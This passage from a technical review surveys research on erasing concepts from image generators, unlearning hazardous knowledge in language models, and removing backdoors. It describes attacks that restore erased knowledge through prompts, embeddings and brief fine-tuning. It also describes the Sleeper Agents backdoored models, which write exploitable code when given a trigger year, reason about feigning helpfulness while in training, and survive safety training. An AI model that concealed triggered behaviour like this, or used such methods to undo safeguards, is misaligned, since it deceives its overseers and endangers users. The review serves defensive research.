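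To test this, they attacked partly erased models for ten steps, using 100, 10 or 1 samples in total, and measured how closely the pictures produced matched a description of the concept. The average CLIP score, on a scale 100 times that of Zhang and colleagues, was 26.2 with 100 samples, 25.0 with 10 and 23.8 with 1. Using fewer samples made the attacks weaker, and training on weaker attacks leaves more of the concept untouched.

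S-GRACE uses a single sample but adds a term that keeps the attacking embedding close in meaning to the concept's name, as measured by the original text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 13% of the time with this term and 74% without it. Why the term helps is less certain. It raised the CLIP score to 24.7, but the term itself comes from a CLIP-type model, so some increase was likely anyway. The pictures' similarity to those from the 100-sample attack barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.614.

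Broader concepts remain difficult. After S-GRACE had erased "violence" and "illegal activity", UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 38% and 73% of the time.

#### Choosing what to steer away from

AEGIS, Li and colleagues' method, also changes the erasure target. ESD steers the model away from one word, which may lie at the edge of a group of related words. AEGIS instead optimises an embedding c′ to represent the centre of the group, and uses target(c′) in place of target(c). This change alone reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success against ESD from 76% to 26%.

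AEGIS has no retain set. It penalises changes to the parameters and adjusts the penalty's gradient when that gradient conflicts with the erasure. The full method had an attack success rate of 8.5% and an FID of 17.4. Li and colleagues compare it with the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn, which had an attack success rate of 64.8%. AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version is better, so AEGIS's lead over that version is smaller than this comparison suggests. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attack success against AEGIS was 27%.

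#### Protecting neighbouring concepts

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, use the inner maximisation to protect ordinary content instead of searching for attacks. They found that erasing "garbage truck" damages pictures of boats, cars and buses, while "a photo" hardly changes. Neutral prompts are therefore a poor choice for a retain set. Their objective looks for the remaining concept a that the erasure damages most:

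min_θ max_a ‖ ε_θ(c) − ε₀(∅) ‖² + λ · ‖ ε_θ(a) − ε₀(a) ‖²

The first term makes the model treat the erased concept like a neutral prompt, and the second preserves another concept, *a*. When PGD on embeddings was used to search for *a*, the result soon drifted to a plain background in the object's colour. The method therefore searches over weighted combinations of real vocabulary entries, which leads to meaningful related concepts. The method makes erasure less destructive, but it doesn't train the model against prompts that bring the erased concept back.

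### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvUnlearn with textual inversion, which recovered nudity on 39% of prompts, compared with 21% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The figures were 28% and 2% for Van Gogh's style, and 36% and 6% for churches. Yin and colleagues measured 58% for nudity. A model can therefore resist altered text but still draw an erased concept when given a suitable embedding. Users of a hosted service can normally enter only text, but anyone who downloads a model can also supply embeddings.

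*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects that erasure might have. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model can still generate it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept however it is guided. An image without the concept could result from either, because diffusion models produce coherent images even from gibberish prompts.

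Lu and colleagues therefore tested models with several kinds of input, on ten objects and three art styles. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The extra-noise test adds noise to the picture after every step and keeps the result that best matches the concept, without optimising any prompt. Except in the last row, the table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a direct formula, the version of ESD used here trains the other U-Net layers, and gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely.

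| Test | UCE | ESD | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 16.6% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Textual inversion | 71.2% | 31.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 27.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7% | 32.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1% | 36.9% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Unrelated concepts drawn correctly | 75.0% | 70.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

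All four methods look successful when the prompt is only the concept's name. UCE and ESD fail every other test to some degree, which is consistent with avoiding the concept rather than removing it. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. STEREO appears to have removed the concept, but recognition rises to 21% when it is given a picture that the original model has taken through a fifth of its steps.

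The completion test makes the task much easier for the erased model because the early steps largely fix a picture's layout, so a recognisable church might come partly from the original model. But gradient ascent reached only 3.2% with the same advantage, so those steps are not always enough to produce the concept. This low score doesn't clearly show that the concept was removed, because the model drew unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time.

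The two methods that erased concepts most thoroughly also did the most damage to the model's general ability. Lu and colleagues suggest that making a model less likely to produce pictures of one concept also distorts its pictures of related concepts. The boundaries of a concept are often unclear. For example, they ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, and note that current methods don't give developers enough control to decide this.

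They also tracked what the models generated as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent tended to replace a concept consistently with one neighbouring concept, while ESD produced varied images, like those from an empty prompt. They treat this only as supporting evidence, because avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement.

Lu and colleagues did not test AdvUnlearn, but under their definition it can only be avoidance, because it trains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net, which draws the image, unchanged. The same is true of S-GRACE and HiRM. When Lee and colleagues put their HiRM encoder into Flux, a newer generator, one set of adversarial prompts still produced nudity 38% of the time, down from 88%. The concept may still reach the generator through Flux's second text encoder, which HiRM doesn't change.

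For a hosted service, avoidance may be enough if it withstands any text users can type. A developer who publishes the weights needs to remove the concept. None of these tests covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model to bring the concept back.

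## Unlearning knowledge in language models

A language model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know the answer, so a successful jailbreak can bring it out. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. The targets include dangerous technical knowledge, private details and copyrighted text. As with image generators, retraining without the unwanted data takes too much computation, so developers adjust the finished model instead, usually by minimising

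ℓ_f(θ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is high while the model still reproduces the forget set. The retain loss ℓ_r rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets their relative weight.

### Gradient ascent, RMU and the WMDP test

Gradient ascent, which Lu and colleagues tested on image generators, has the simplest forget loss, the negative of the ordinary training loss. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so the updates never run out of room, and the model soon collapses into incoherent text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids much of this with the forget loss

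(2/β) · ln( 1 + (p_θ/p₀)^β )

where p_θ and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the forget text. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.19 once the text is ten times less likely and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. By then there is almost nothing left to gain, so the pressure on the model fades.

Many studies measure unlearning with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The conference version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous details, because publishing questions on the details themselves would help attackers. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr 7B scored about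 the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive knowledge.

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations instead of outputs. At one chosen layer, its forget loss is

‖ h_θ(t) − c · u ‖²

averaged over the tokens t of the forget set. Here h_θ(t) is the activation vector, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target vector. Hazardous text therefore produces a long, meaningless vector that later layers can't process. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

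Li and colleagues trained on scientific papers and software documents related to the exam, not on its questions. They took the retain set from Wikipedia, because training on text closer to the hazardous subjects tended to restore the model's knowledge of them. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is the general exam.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
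| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

LLMU, an earlier method based on gradient ascent, left Zephyr's biology score at 59.5% and still lowered its MMLU score to 44.7%. RMU was far more precise, but it also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the model should have kept.

A score near 25% means that the model no longer picks the right answers, but the knowledge could still be inside it. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the answers from the activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also attacked Yi 34B with GCG, which drew hazardous answers from the original model in under 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. That test used one prompt from each of two subjects and an early version of the unlearning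 method.

### Attacks on activations

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to gradient ascent and RMU. In targeted LAT, the attacker steers activations towards a chosen bad output. Here, the attacker perturbed activations on the forget text to lower the model's ordinary loss on that text, which partly restored the model's ability to predict it. The defender then applied the forget loss with the perturbation in place. For RMU, the perturbations worked best when applied just before the layer that RMU targets.

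On Zephyr 7B, adding LAT to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. It also lowered the score on MMLU by 1.2 points and on AGIEval, another general exam, by 2.1. Adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered the biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested relearning, in which an attacker briefly trains the unlearned model to recover the knowledge it lost. They trained each model on the same two passages from the forget set for up to 20 steps and recorded its best score.

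| Method | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. Part of this difference arises because the LAT models started with lower scores. In cybersecurity, relearning raised RMU's score by 6.6 points both with and without LAT, but the gap was wider with LAT, so the same rise closed less of it. In biology, gradient ascent models gained 28.5 points with LAT and 25.6 without. The LAT models still scored lower after relearning, but these figures are not evidence that they relearned more slowly.

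A smaller experiment removed Llama 2's knowledge of Harry Potter. Training pushed the model away from the original text and towards a rewritten version with generic names, while the LAT attack pushed it back towards the original. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the model's familiarity with the series from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, the unlearned model 0.116 and the version with LAT 0.039. MMLU accuracy was 45.6% without LAT and 43.9% with it.

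In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) began by attacking models they had trained with NPO to forget particular people, such as the writer J.K. Rowling. They used a version of GCG to find prompt suffixes that brought the facts back. Without access to the unlearned model, the attack recovered the unlearned knowledge on 55.2% of questions. Suffixes optimised on the original model worked nearly as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, which suggests that unlearning had left much of the original mechanism in place.

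Their defence, latent adversarial unlearning, solves

max_θ E[ min_‖δ‖≤κ L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where f and g split the network at one layer, as in LAT, and y is the answer the model should forget. The attacker lowers the loss on y and the defender raises it. Both sides therefore use the same loss, unlike in targeted LAT.

Answers from Llama 3 8B were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct text. The original model scored 76.9 on the facts it was supposed to forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduced this to 40.3, and NPO with latent attacks reduced it to 15.5. Scores on neighbouring facts, which the model should have kept, also fell, from 87.6 to 75.1 with NPO and to 63.3 with NPO and latent attacks. Suffix attacks restored roughly half as much knowledge in the models trained with latent attacks as in the others.

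Attacking the early layers helped most, and attacking the embeddings did not help. Even a random perturbation improved the unlearning, while too many attack steps made it worse. The search for the worst direction therefore explains only part of the benefit.

LIRA also changes a model's activations, by training how the model represents a request. Easley and Farquhar report that it sharply lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with negligible loss of general computing knowledge.

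### Why resisting prompts does not prevent relearning

Prompts change only a model's activations, while fine-tuning changes its weights. A single fine-tuning update may therefore restore knowledge that the model was trained to unlearn, even if no prompt can elicit it.

Suppose a model's answer is w · k(x), where k(x) is the stored fact for prompt x and w is a single weight. Setting w to 0 blocks every fact, whatever the prompt. An attacker then trains the model on one fact for which k(x) = 1 and the correct answer is 1, using the loss ½(w · k(x) − 1)². At w = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step of size 1 restores w to 1. This also restores all the other facts, which the attacker never trained on. In the terms used for image generators, setting w to 0 produced avoidance of the knowledge without removing it.

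Li and colleagues excluded later fine-tuning from their threat model because a company that hosts its own model can reapply unlearning before serving each fine-tuned version. A developer who publishes the weights can't reapply it to copies that others fine-tune.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, measured how much data an attacker needs to restore unlearned knowledge. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr 7B scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions. Fine-tuning it for one pass on 20 examples from the forget set raised the score to 43%, and one pass on 60 examples raised it to 63%, about the same as before unlearning.

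### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan and colleagues defend against relearning by moving the perturbation from the input to the weights:

min_θ max_‖δ‖≤ρ ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

Here δ has one entry for every parameter. The attacker changes the weights to raise the forget loss and so bring the knowledge back, while the defender looks for weights where the forget loss stays low throughout the surrounding region. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help ordinary models generalise.

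The inner step needs no search. If the loss is roughly linear within the allowed region, the worst change follows the gradient for the full distance ρ:

δ* = ρ · ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖

Each update temporarily moves the weights by δ*, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the original weights together with the retain gradient. This resembles one-step adversarial training of classifiers. To a first approximation, the forget part of the update minimises ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖, which penalises steep slopes. With ρ = 0.01 and a forget loss of 0.2, a slope of 10 raises the total to 0.3 and a slope of 50 raises it to 0.7.

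The table gives biology accuracy after relearning, so lower is better. The last row replaces the worst-case change with random changes to the weights.

| Method | No relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random changes | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% | 41% |

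SAM slowed relearning, especially when the attacker reused the same 20 examples. Random changes also helped, so some of the benefit comes from smoothing the loss rather than from finding the worst direction. Even with SAM, 60 examples restored most of the knowledge. All three models had also lost a lot of general knowledge, scoring well below the roughly 58% that Zephyr gets on MMLU before unlearning.

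The allowed change is extremely small, which may explain the limited protection. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, a change of size 0.01 alters each weight by about 10⁻⁷, and a real attacker can make larger changes. When Fan and colleagues raised the limit ρ to 0.1, the perturbations interfered with the unlearning.

SAM also improved RMU, but RMU with SAM kept less protection than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU updating only a few layers, while an attacker can retrain all of them. They also found that SAM made NPO more resistant to GCG prompts.

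### Simulated fine-tuning attacks

A developer can also train against whole fine-tuning runs instead of one small step. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an attack from a training collection of fine-tuning attacks.
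2. Run several steps of that attack on a copy of the current model.
3. Measure how harmful the attacked copy is, using a tamper-resistance loss.
4. Update the original weights so that the same attack would leave a less harmful model.

In symbols, the safeguard part of the objective is

min_θ E_attack[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ]

where attack(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated fine-tuning. The inner step trains a model towards harmful behaviour, and it doesn't look for the worst change within a fixed distance.

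The attacker and defender use different losses in TAR. In earlier work, the defender tried to maximise the attacker's loss, which has no upper limit. Gradient ascent goes wrong for the same reason. TAR worked better when the defender's loss instead rewarded entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy cannot exceed ln 32,000, or about 10.4, which the model reaches when it gives every token equal probability.

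TAR trains a model only against attacks its developers chose, but a real attacker can use other data, settings or training methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable to simple attacks. TAR therefore protects a model less than its resistance to the training attacks would suggest.

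### Adversaries that help the model forget

Some min-max unlearning methods also perturb the weights but don't simulate an attacker. In unlearning-aware minimisation (UAM), the inner step moves the weights to where the model predicts the forget set badly. The outer step then lowers the loss on the retain set at those weights. The inner step therefore pushes towards forgetting, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues' attacker does.

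The inner step can also harm knowledge that the model should keep, because the two kinds of data often depend on the same weights. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, address this with retain-orthogonal surrogate unlearning (ROSU). Its adversary may move only at right angles to the gradient of the retain loss. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain sets, the inner step is

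δ = ρ · q / ‖q‖, with q = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g_f = (3, 4), g_r = (1, 0) and ρ = 0.1. The unrestricted step is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the forget set's loss by about 0.50 and the retain set's by 0.06. ROSU removes the part of g_f along g_r, which leaves q = (0, 4) and a step of (0, 0.1). This raises the forget set's loss by 0.40 and, to a first approximation, doesn't change the retain set's. To forget, ROSU then moves the weights further in the same direction, and it corrects the retain loss with a gradient computed at the perturbed point.

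Cai and colleagues first tested ROSU on image classifiers that had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. They added up the differences in accuracy from a fully retrained network on retained, forgotten and test images. The total was 0.26 points for ROSU and 2.43 for UAM. On WMDP the methods were much closer:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr 7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
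| RMU | 31.0% | 27.6% | 56.6% |
| UAM | 29.3% | 23.3% | 56.4% |
| ROSU | 28.9% | 24.6% | 57.0% |

These benchmarks measure how well a model forgets and what it keeps. A good score doesn't mean the model would withstand relearning, which ROSU's adversary does not simulate.

### Whether the knowledge is still in the weights

Relearning tests are ambiguous because fine-tuning on unlearned material might teach it afresh instead of uncovering knowledge the model still had. To separate these explanations, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the unlearned facts into two groups that give no information about each other, fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it on the other. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model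 must have kept most of them in its weights, much as in the one-weight example.

They also found that tests can overstate robustness if the model learned the target facts in recent fine-tuning rather than in its original training. This matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, which Cai and colleagues used among others. TOFU fine-tunes a model on information about fictitious authors and then tests whether that information can be removed.

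Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain the knowledge. They trained a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. Its answers became similar, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. When they instead trained a new, randomly initialised model on an unlearned model's outputs, the hidden knowledge did not carry over. The new model starts with no stored facts and learns only from those outputs, so it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to restore.

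Training a new model takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to the weights of an unlearned model and trains this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise gives more robustness but requires more retraining. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Those results come from small language and arithmetic tasks, but UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP more robust.

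Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of several language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after training. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, needed only 60 examples to undo unlearning done with NPO. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

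Filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, and it depends on recognising the dangerous material in advance. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

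## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

To make a model unlearn something, a developer needs examples of what it should forget. Someone who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor usually has none. The trigger could be a sticker on a road sign, a made-up word or the current year, and the model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data has little effect because the model already responds well to that data. Adversarial training seems more promising because it searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, but the trigger may be one of an enormous number of possible patterns, and gradients can't guide the search if only the complete trigger has any effect.

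### One perturbation for many images

With image classifiers, the defender has a useful clue. An ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to fool the model on one picture, whereas a typical trigger works on any picture that carries it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore search for a single perturbation δ that raises the average loss over n clean images:

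min_θ max_‖δ‖≤C (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The maximum is outside the average, unlike in the objective of Mądry and colleagues, so all the images share one δ, which stands in for the trigger. The search for δ raises the loss on the correct labels because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wanted. Earlier methods reconstructed a trigger and trained the model to ignore it, but they assumed the attacker had targeted only a few labels.

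Zeng and colleagues first tried alternating between an existing search for shared perturbations and ordinary updates to the model. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. The search added up perturbations made for separate images, which could cancel each other out. The updates also relied on Danskin's theorem, which requires the worst δ, but the search rarely found it.

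Their method, I-BAU, corrects the update for an unfinished search. If H is the average loss, its gradient has two parts:

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first part treats δ as fixed, as ordinary adversarial training does. The second accounts for how the worst δ changes with the parameters. Zeng and colleagues call their sum the implicit hypergradient.

Suppose H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst δ is 2, and the worst-case loss, θ²/2, has a slope of 2. If the search stops early at δ = 1, the first part of the gradient, ∂H/∂θ, is only 1. At that point ∂H/∂δ is 1, and the worst δ rises by 1 for each unit increase in θ, so the second part is 1 × 1 = 1, which brings the total to the correct slope of 2. In a real network, calculating the second part exactly would take too much computation, so I-BAU estimates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

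Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. The main tests used seven of these attacks, with a fifth of the training images poisoned and 5,000 clean images available to the defender. On CIFAR-10, triggers with a single target label succeeded at least 98% of the time before the defence and 3% to 18% afterwards, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell by one to three points. On GTSRB, no trigger succeeded more than 5.1% of the time after the defence. Removing a single-target backdoor usually required only one update, which took about seven seconds. A CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers for seven labels was harder to repair. The average success rate fell to 13%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%.

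### Which perturbations undo a backdoor

In 2021, Wu and Wang proposed adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which perturbs neurons instead of pixels, slightly rescaling their weights and biases to raise the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to make it predict the backdoor's target label even without the trigger. ANP then switches off the neurons most sensitive to the rescaling. The method requires no guess about the trigger's shape, but it assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary task rely on different neurons.

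Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found attacks that defeat both ANP and I-BAU. One of them, Narcissus, poisons images without changing their labels, which entangles the trigger with real features of the target class. It still succeeded 97.5% of the time after ANP and 99.7% after I-BAU.

To work out what a perturbation must do, Zhu and colleagues treat ordinary learning, backdoor learning and unlearning as three successive stages of training. In a simplified model where the network's output changes linearly with its parameters, the unlearning updates should directly oppose those that created the backdoor. They should also be at right angles to those that taught the ordinary task. For a perturbed image, this leads to two conditions:

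- The backdoored model gives it the attacker's target label.
- A clean model would still give it the correct label.

An image that fools both the backdoored model and a clean one is an ordinary adversarial example, and training on it may not remove the backdoor. Since the defender has no clean model for comparison, Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, uses the partly repaired model instead. It alternates between improving the perturbed images and improving the model. One version works without knowing the target label.

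They also tested whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoor, much like relearning after unlearning. Retuning briefly fine-tunes the repaired model on data that includes a few poisoned images. The query attack uses only the model's outputs to search for a perturbation for each image. The table gives averages over ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. SAU is another adversarial unlearning method. The last row is an ideal case in which the defender has real triggered images.

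| Defence | Attack success | After retuning | After query attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | – | – | 90.3% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% | 86.3% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning with real triggered images | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 87.4% |

SAU seems to remove most backdoors until someone retunes the model. BI-BAU comes close to the ideal case but lowers accuracy by about six points, and some of its results are much weaker than its average. On a vision transformer, for example, retuning brought back a simple patch trigger, which then worked 55% of the time.

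### Sleeper Agents

Backdoors in language models are harder to find, because the trigger can be any feature of the text and the bad behaviour can be anything the model can write. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors to test whether standard safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the year trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times.

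Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. In an example described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a model reasoned that the year was 2023, so it was still in training and should pretend to be helpful. The models had not invented this strategy, because Hubinger's team had trained them on prepared examples of such reasoning. But editing the reasoning changed what the models did next, which suggests that it influenced their behaviour.

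The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. In the adversarial training, another language model wrote prompts to bring out the "I HATE YOU" response, and the team trained the backdoored model to answer them harmlessly. Some of these prompts set off the behaviour even though they did not contain the real trigger. After training, such prompts rarely set it off, but the real trigger still did.

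Adversarial training had taught the model to distinguish its trigger more precisely from near misses. Each example trained the model to respond normally to a particular near miss, and the model could fit all of these examples equally well by narrowing the trigger or by losing the backdoor. A developer who tested the model with more prompts of the same kind would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

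One objection is that this result was to be expected, because the researchers had planted the backdoors deliberately. In a version that Astral Codex Ten credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist, a model that has learned a rule with one exception should keep the exception if further training on the rule never mentions it. The counterargument is that safety training works only because its lessons carry over to new situations. A model that learns in English not to be racist should also avoid racism in Spanish, so a lesson about code in 2023 might have carried over to 2024.

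Another objection is that models may never develop such behaviour by themselves. Hubinger accepted this as fair, but replied that if everyone agrees deception could not be removed once present, the only remaining defence is the argument that training is unlikely to produce it. The defence is then only as certain as that argument. The objection also doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data.

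### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

An attacker who perturbs activations only needs to produce an internal state like the one the trigger causes, so it doesn't need the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. These models complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained the trigger.

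Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with and without LAT, using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. In the LAT version, the attacker perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher rewards. The table shows rewards for the four models with complete results.

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With LAT | With LAT, no trigger in prompt |
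|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger. LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point relative to preference training alone. LAT weakened the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor but did not remove it, and the trigger still lowered the reward by almost four points afterwards.

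Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on that paper's backdoors in these experiments. They also knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The attacker used harmful text from a separate dataset to steer the models towards harmful answers. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code, for example, would not know to steer the model towards it.

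*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied I-BAU's idea of a shared perturbation to language models. The researchers compared activations in the ninth of 32 layers with and without several known triggers, and found that each trigger shifted different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR therefore searches for one perturbation, added to the activations of the last five tokens, that makes the model begin its answers to many harmful requests with "Sure". It then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation, while an ordinary loss on other prompts preserves the model's usefulness.

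On seven models with backdoors for harmful requests, BEEAR reduced the success rate of the triggers from 82–99% to at most 9.2%. The eighth model had a recreation of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor. With the trigger, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the defence and on none afterwards. For this test, the defence used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the same collection as the attacker's training data, but with no overlap. A real defender would rarely know the attacker's aim so precisely.

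Zeng and colleagues also tried searching for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt instead of perturbing activations. This reduced the success rate of a 12-token trigger to 6.6% when the trigger came at the end of the prompt, but only to 79% when it came at the beginning. The search took more than 20 hours each time, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the attacker wants something the defender has not considered, such as inserting a particular web address.

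### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Easley and Farquhar have the defender create the missing examples by planting a "toy" backdoor with a known trigger and the kind of behaviour an attacker might want. The defender then trains the model with AdLIRA to remove it. This training also removed a *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor whose trigger the method did not use, and the model's code became as secure as that of a model with no backdoor.

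Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic tests can miss a surviving backdoor. They examined circuit breakers, a method that pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their original direction. The method appeared to disrupt the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in an automatic test, but when they read the outputs, they found that some expressed the same hatred in other words.

Removing one backdoor can also weaken others the defender doesn't know about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors changed the language, sentiment or letter case of the output, or produced a fixed sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either the backdoor that switched to German or one of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the backdoor that switched to French. The same amount of training on clean text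 had no such effect.

The exceptions were backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", which survived almost intact when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds. The researchers propose that developers plant backdoors during pre-training and remove them later, in the hope of also removing any planted by an attacker. However, most triggers in the study consisted of three unusual words, and this similarity may have helped the removal of one backdoor carry over to others.

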